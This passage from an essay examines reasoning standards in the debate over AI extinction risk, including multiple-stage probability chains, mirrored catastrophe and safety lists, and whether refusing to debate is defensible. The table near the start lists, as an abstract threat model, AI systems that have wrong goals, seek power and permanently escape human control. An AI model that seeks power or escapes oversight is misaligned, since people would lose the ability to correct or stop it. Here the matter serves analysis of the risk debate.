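Skeptics in the 2023 study argued that extinction is unlikely because it would require many things to go wrong. Yudkowsky calls a common error in such arguments the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them, making almost anything look unlikely. His example, quoted in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination, which Trump then won.

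The skeptics' calculation has a mirror image, as the concerned participant Teshi observed. Here are two invented lists, in which every item has an 80 percent chance, given the ones above it:

| | Steps to catastrophe | Conditions for a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers build AI far more capable than people | Researchers learn to align such systems |
| 2 | Companies deploy it | Every leading company uses the method |
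| 3 | Some systems have the wrong goals | The method keeps working as systems improve |
| 4 | Those systems seek power | Nobody steals a system and removes its safeguards |
| 5 | People fail to stop them | Armies don't cut corners |
| 6 | The loss of control is permanent | People catch the remaining failures in time |
| All six | 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% | 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% |

A skeptic concludes from the left column that catastrophe is unlikely, and an advocate concludes from the right column that safety is unlikely. The two probabilities add up to 52 percent, but they should add up to 100 if catastrophe and safety are the only possible outcomes. If the individual figures are right, at least one column leaves out some of the ways its outcome could happen.

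Both columns leave out routes to their outcomes. The right column omits the possibility that developers never build such systems, which would keep humanity safe even if nobody has learned to align them. The left column omits Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which societies break down without any AI seeking power. The missing routes account for the other 48 points, so the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent if they all lead to safety and 74 percent if they all lead to catastrophe. Multiplication can't show where in that range the answer lies, because that depends on what happens when an item on one of the lists fails.

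Yudkowsky's first warning, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that each stage's probability has to assume that the earlier stages have happened. If the first step has an 80 percent chance and each of the five later ones, given what came before, has 95 percent, the total is 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 62 percent. Making the same change to the safe outcome also gives 62 percent, and the two add up to 124 percent, so at least one estimate is too high. Caution about individual steps can also mislead. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for any step will give any ten-step story at most about an 11 percent chance.

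*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns advocates and others of the opposite error, that a long list of ways for something to happen can make it look too likely. Six independent routes to catastrophe with a 10 percent chance each give a total chance of 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. But if all six require superintelligence, which has a 20 percent chance of arriving, and each then has an independent 50 percent chance, the total is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or just under 20 percent. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall.

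Carlsmith states his probabilities conditionally, as Yudkowsky asks, and he later raised his estimate, so the method allows different answers. Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5 percent is harder to reconcile with his own warning. If it depended on six claims all being true, he would have to be about 99.9 percent sure of each. He would probably reply that many separate routes lead to disaster, but he would then have to show that they don't all depend on the same doubtful assumption. The skeptics have to explain why people would be safe if not everything on their list came true.

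### "Debating them gives them legitimacy"

It is hard to find anyone prominent in the AI dispute who openly refuses to debate on this ground. Pinker turned Alexander down for a different reason. Among critics, Loi and colleagues come closest, since they demand that longtermists first give up their method of assessing risk. Among advocates, Alexander comes closest, since he is impatient with the skeptics' arguments.

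Fantl offers the most careful defense of refusing. To be open-minded toward an argument, in his sense, is to be willing to lose some confidence if, after spending time on it, you find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. His case against always being open-minded has three parts:

1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you can't find the flaw in an argument against it. Most people who hear Zeno's ancient proof that nothing moves are in this position.
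2. If you know something, you should do what it gives you decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it.
3. If an argument is misleading, you normally have decisive reason not to let it change your mind.

It follows that you should disregard an argument you know to be misleading. You might still discuss it to persuade an audience or understand a friend, but Fantl warns that this easily becomes manipulative if you hide that nothing could change your mind. He compares hiding it to a realtor concealing that a house's sellers are avowed Nazis. In the last chapter of his book, he also argues against inviting campus speakers if you know that what they say is false and demeaning.

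Fantl's rule applies equally to everyone, so an advocate and a critic can both cite it. But they can't both be right to use it against each other's main conclusion, because nobody can know something false. If one person knows that AI will cause a catastrophe, nobody knows that it won't. Fantl acknowledges that people who only think they know will misapply the rule. He compares it to the rule that an empty gun is safe to fire, which is true but dangerous for anyone who wrongly believes the gun is empty.

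Most people in this dispute can't use the rule, even by their own account. An advocate who puts the risk at 20 percent thinks humanity will probably survive, so she can't claim to know that arguments for survival are misleading. A superforecaster who puts it at 0.38 percent may feel closer to knowledge, but he accepts that he could be wrong and should listen to arguments that he is. The rule is more useful for narrower claims. An advocate may know that AI systems sometimes pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and a critic may know that some AI products sold today don't work. Each can disregard a clever argument to the contrary.

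Kelly is more wary of dismissing arguments this way, because someone who rejects all later evidence once he has formed a view will end up believing whatever he happened to read first. A student who began with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would be entitled to ignore Narayanan and Kapoor, and vice versa. Fantl replies that this matters only if the student didn't really know his view was true. He also thinks that anyone who complains "You haven't engaged with my argument" has to show that the other side doesn't know what it claims to know. This is not difficult to show for claims about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

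Lack of time is a much more common reason for not replying, and a better one. Kelly holds that how long to spend on an argument depends on what else a person could be doing, so someone with a plane to catch may stop reading. If Yudkowsky may skip a long rebuttal by Pope, then Pinker may skip a long reply by Alexander. But a person who hasn't read a rebuttal hasn't learned whether it is right, so she can't cite her own silence as evidence that it is wrong. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for someone who finds time to write about an opponent's character but not about the argument. And it is a weaker excuse for people who are paid to argue about AI risk, on either side, than for a researcher who spends her days auditing loan software.

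### The six standards side by side

| Standard | Who meets it | Who falls short | When unequal treatment is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the literature first | Thorstad on instrumental convergence; the skeptics in the 2023 study | Alexander, judging the 2022 skeptics largely by a summary; Loi and colleagues, on whether advocates think superintelligence inevitable | People who say an argument fails owe more reading than people who leave it alone |
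| Extraordinary claims need strong evidence | Carlsmith, who shows how he reached his number | Yudkowsky and Soares, above 95 percent; LeCun, near zero; to a lesser extent Narayanan and Kapoor, on the effect of restrictions | Costlier or more dangerous proposals need more justification |
| Look at their funding or psychology | Salvaggio, in part | Narayanan and Kapoor, who concentrate on what pushes estimates up; advocates who reduce ethics research to a fight over status | The audience has to trust someone's judgment or selection of facts |
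| Look at their forecasting record | Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject it for both sides on extinction | Critics and advocates who mention only the other side's misses | The record covers the same kind of question |
| Long chains are unreliable | Carlsmith, on conditional probabilities; Teshi, on the mirror image | Anyone who multiplies toward only one outcome; Yudkowsky, unless his routes are independent | One list really does cover nearly every route |
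| Debating them gives them legitimacy | No clear case of anyone invoking it | Loi and colleagues, who ask for a main concession before dialogue | The person refusing really knows the claim is false; lack of time excuses silence, but not a verdict |
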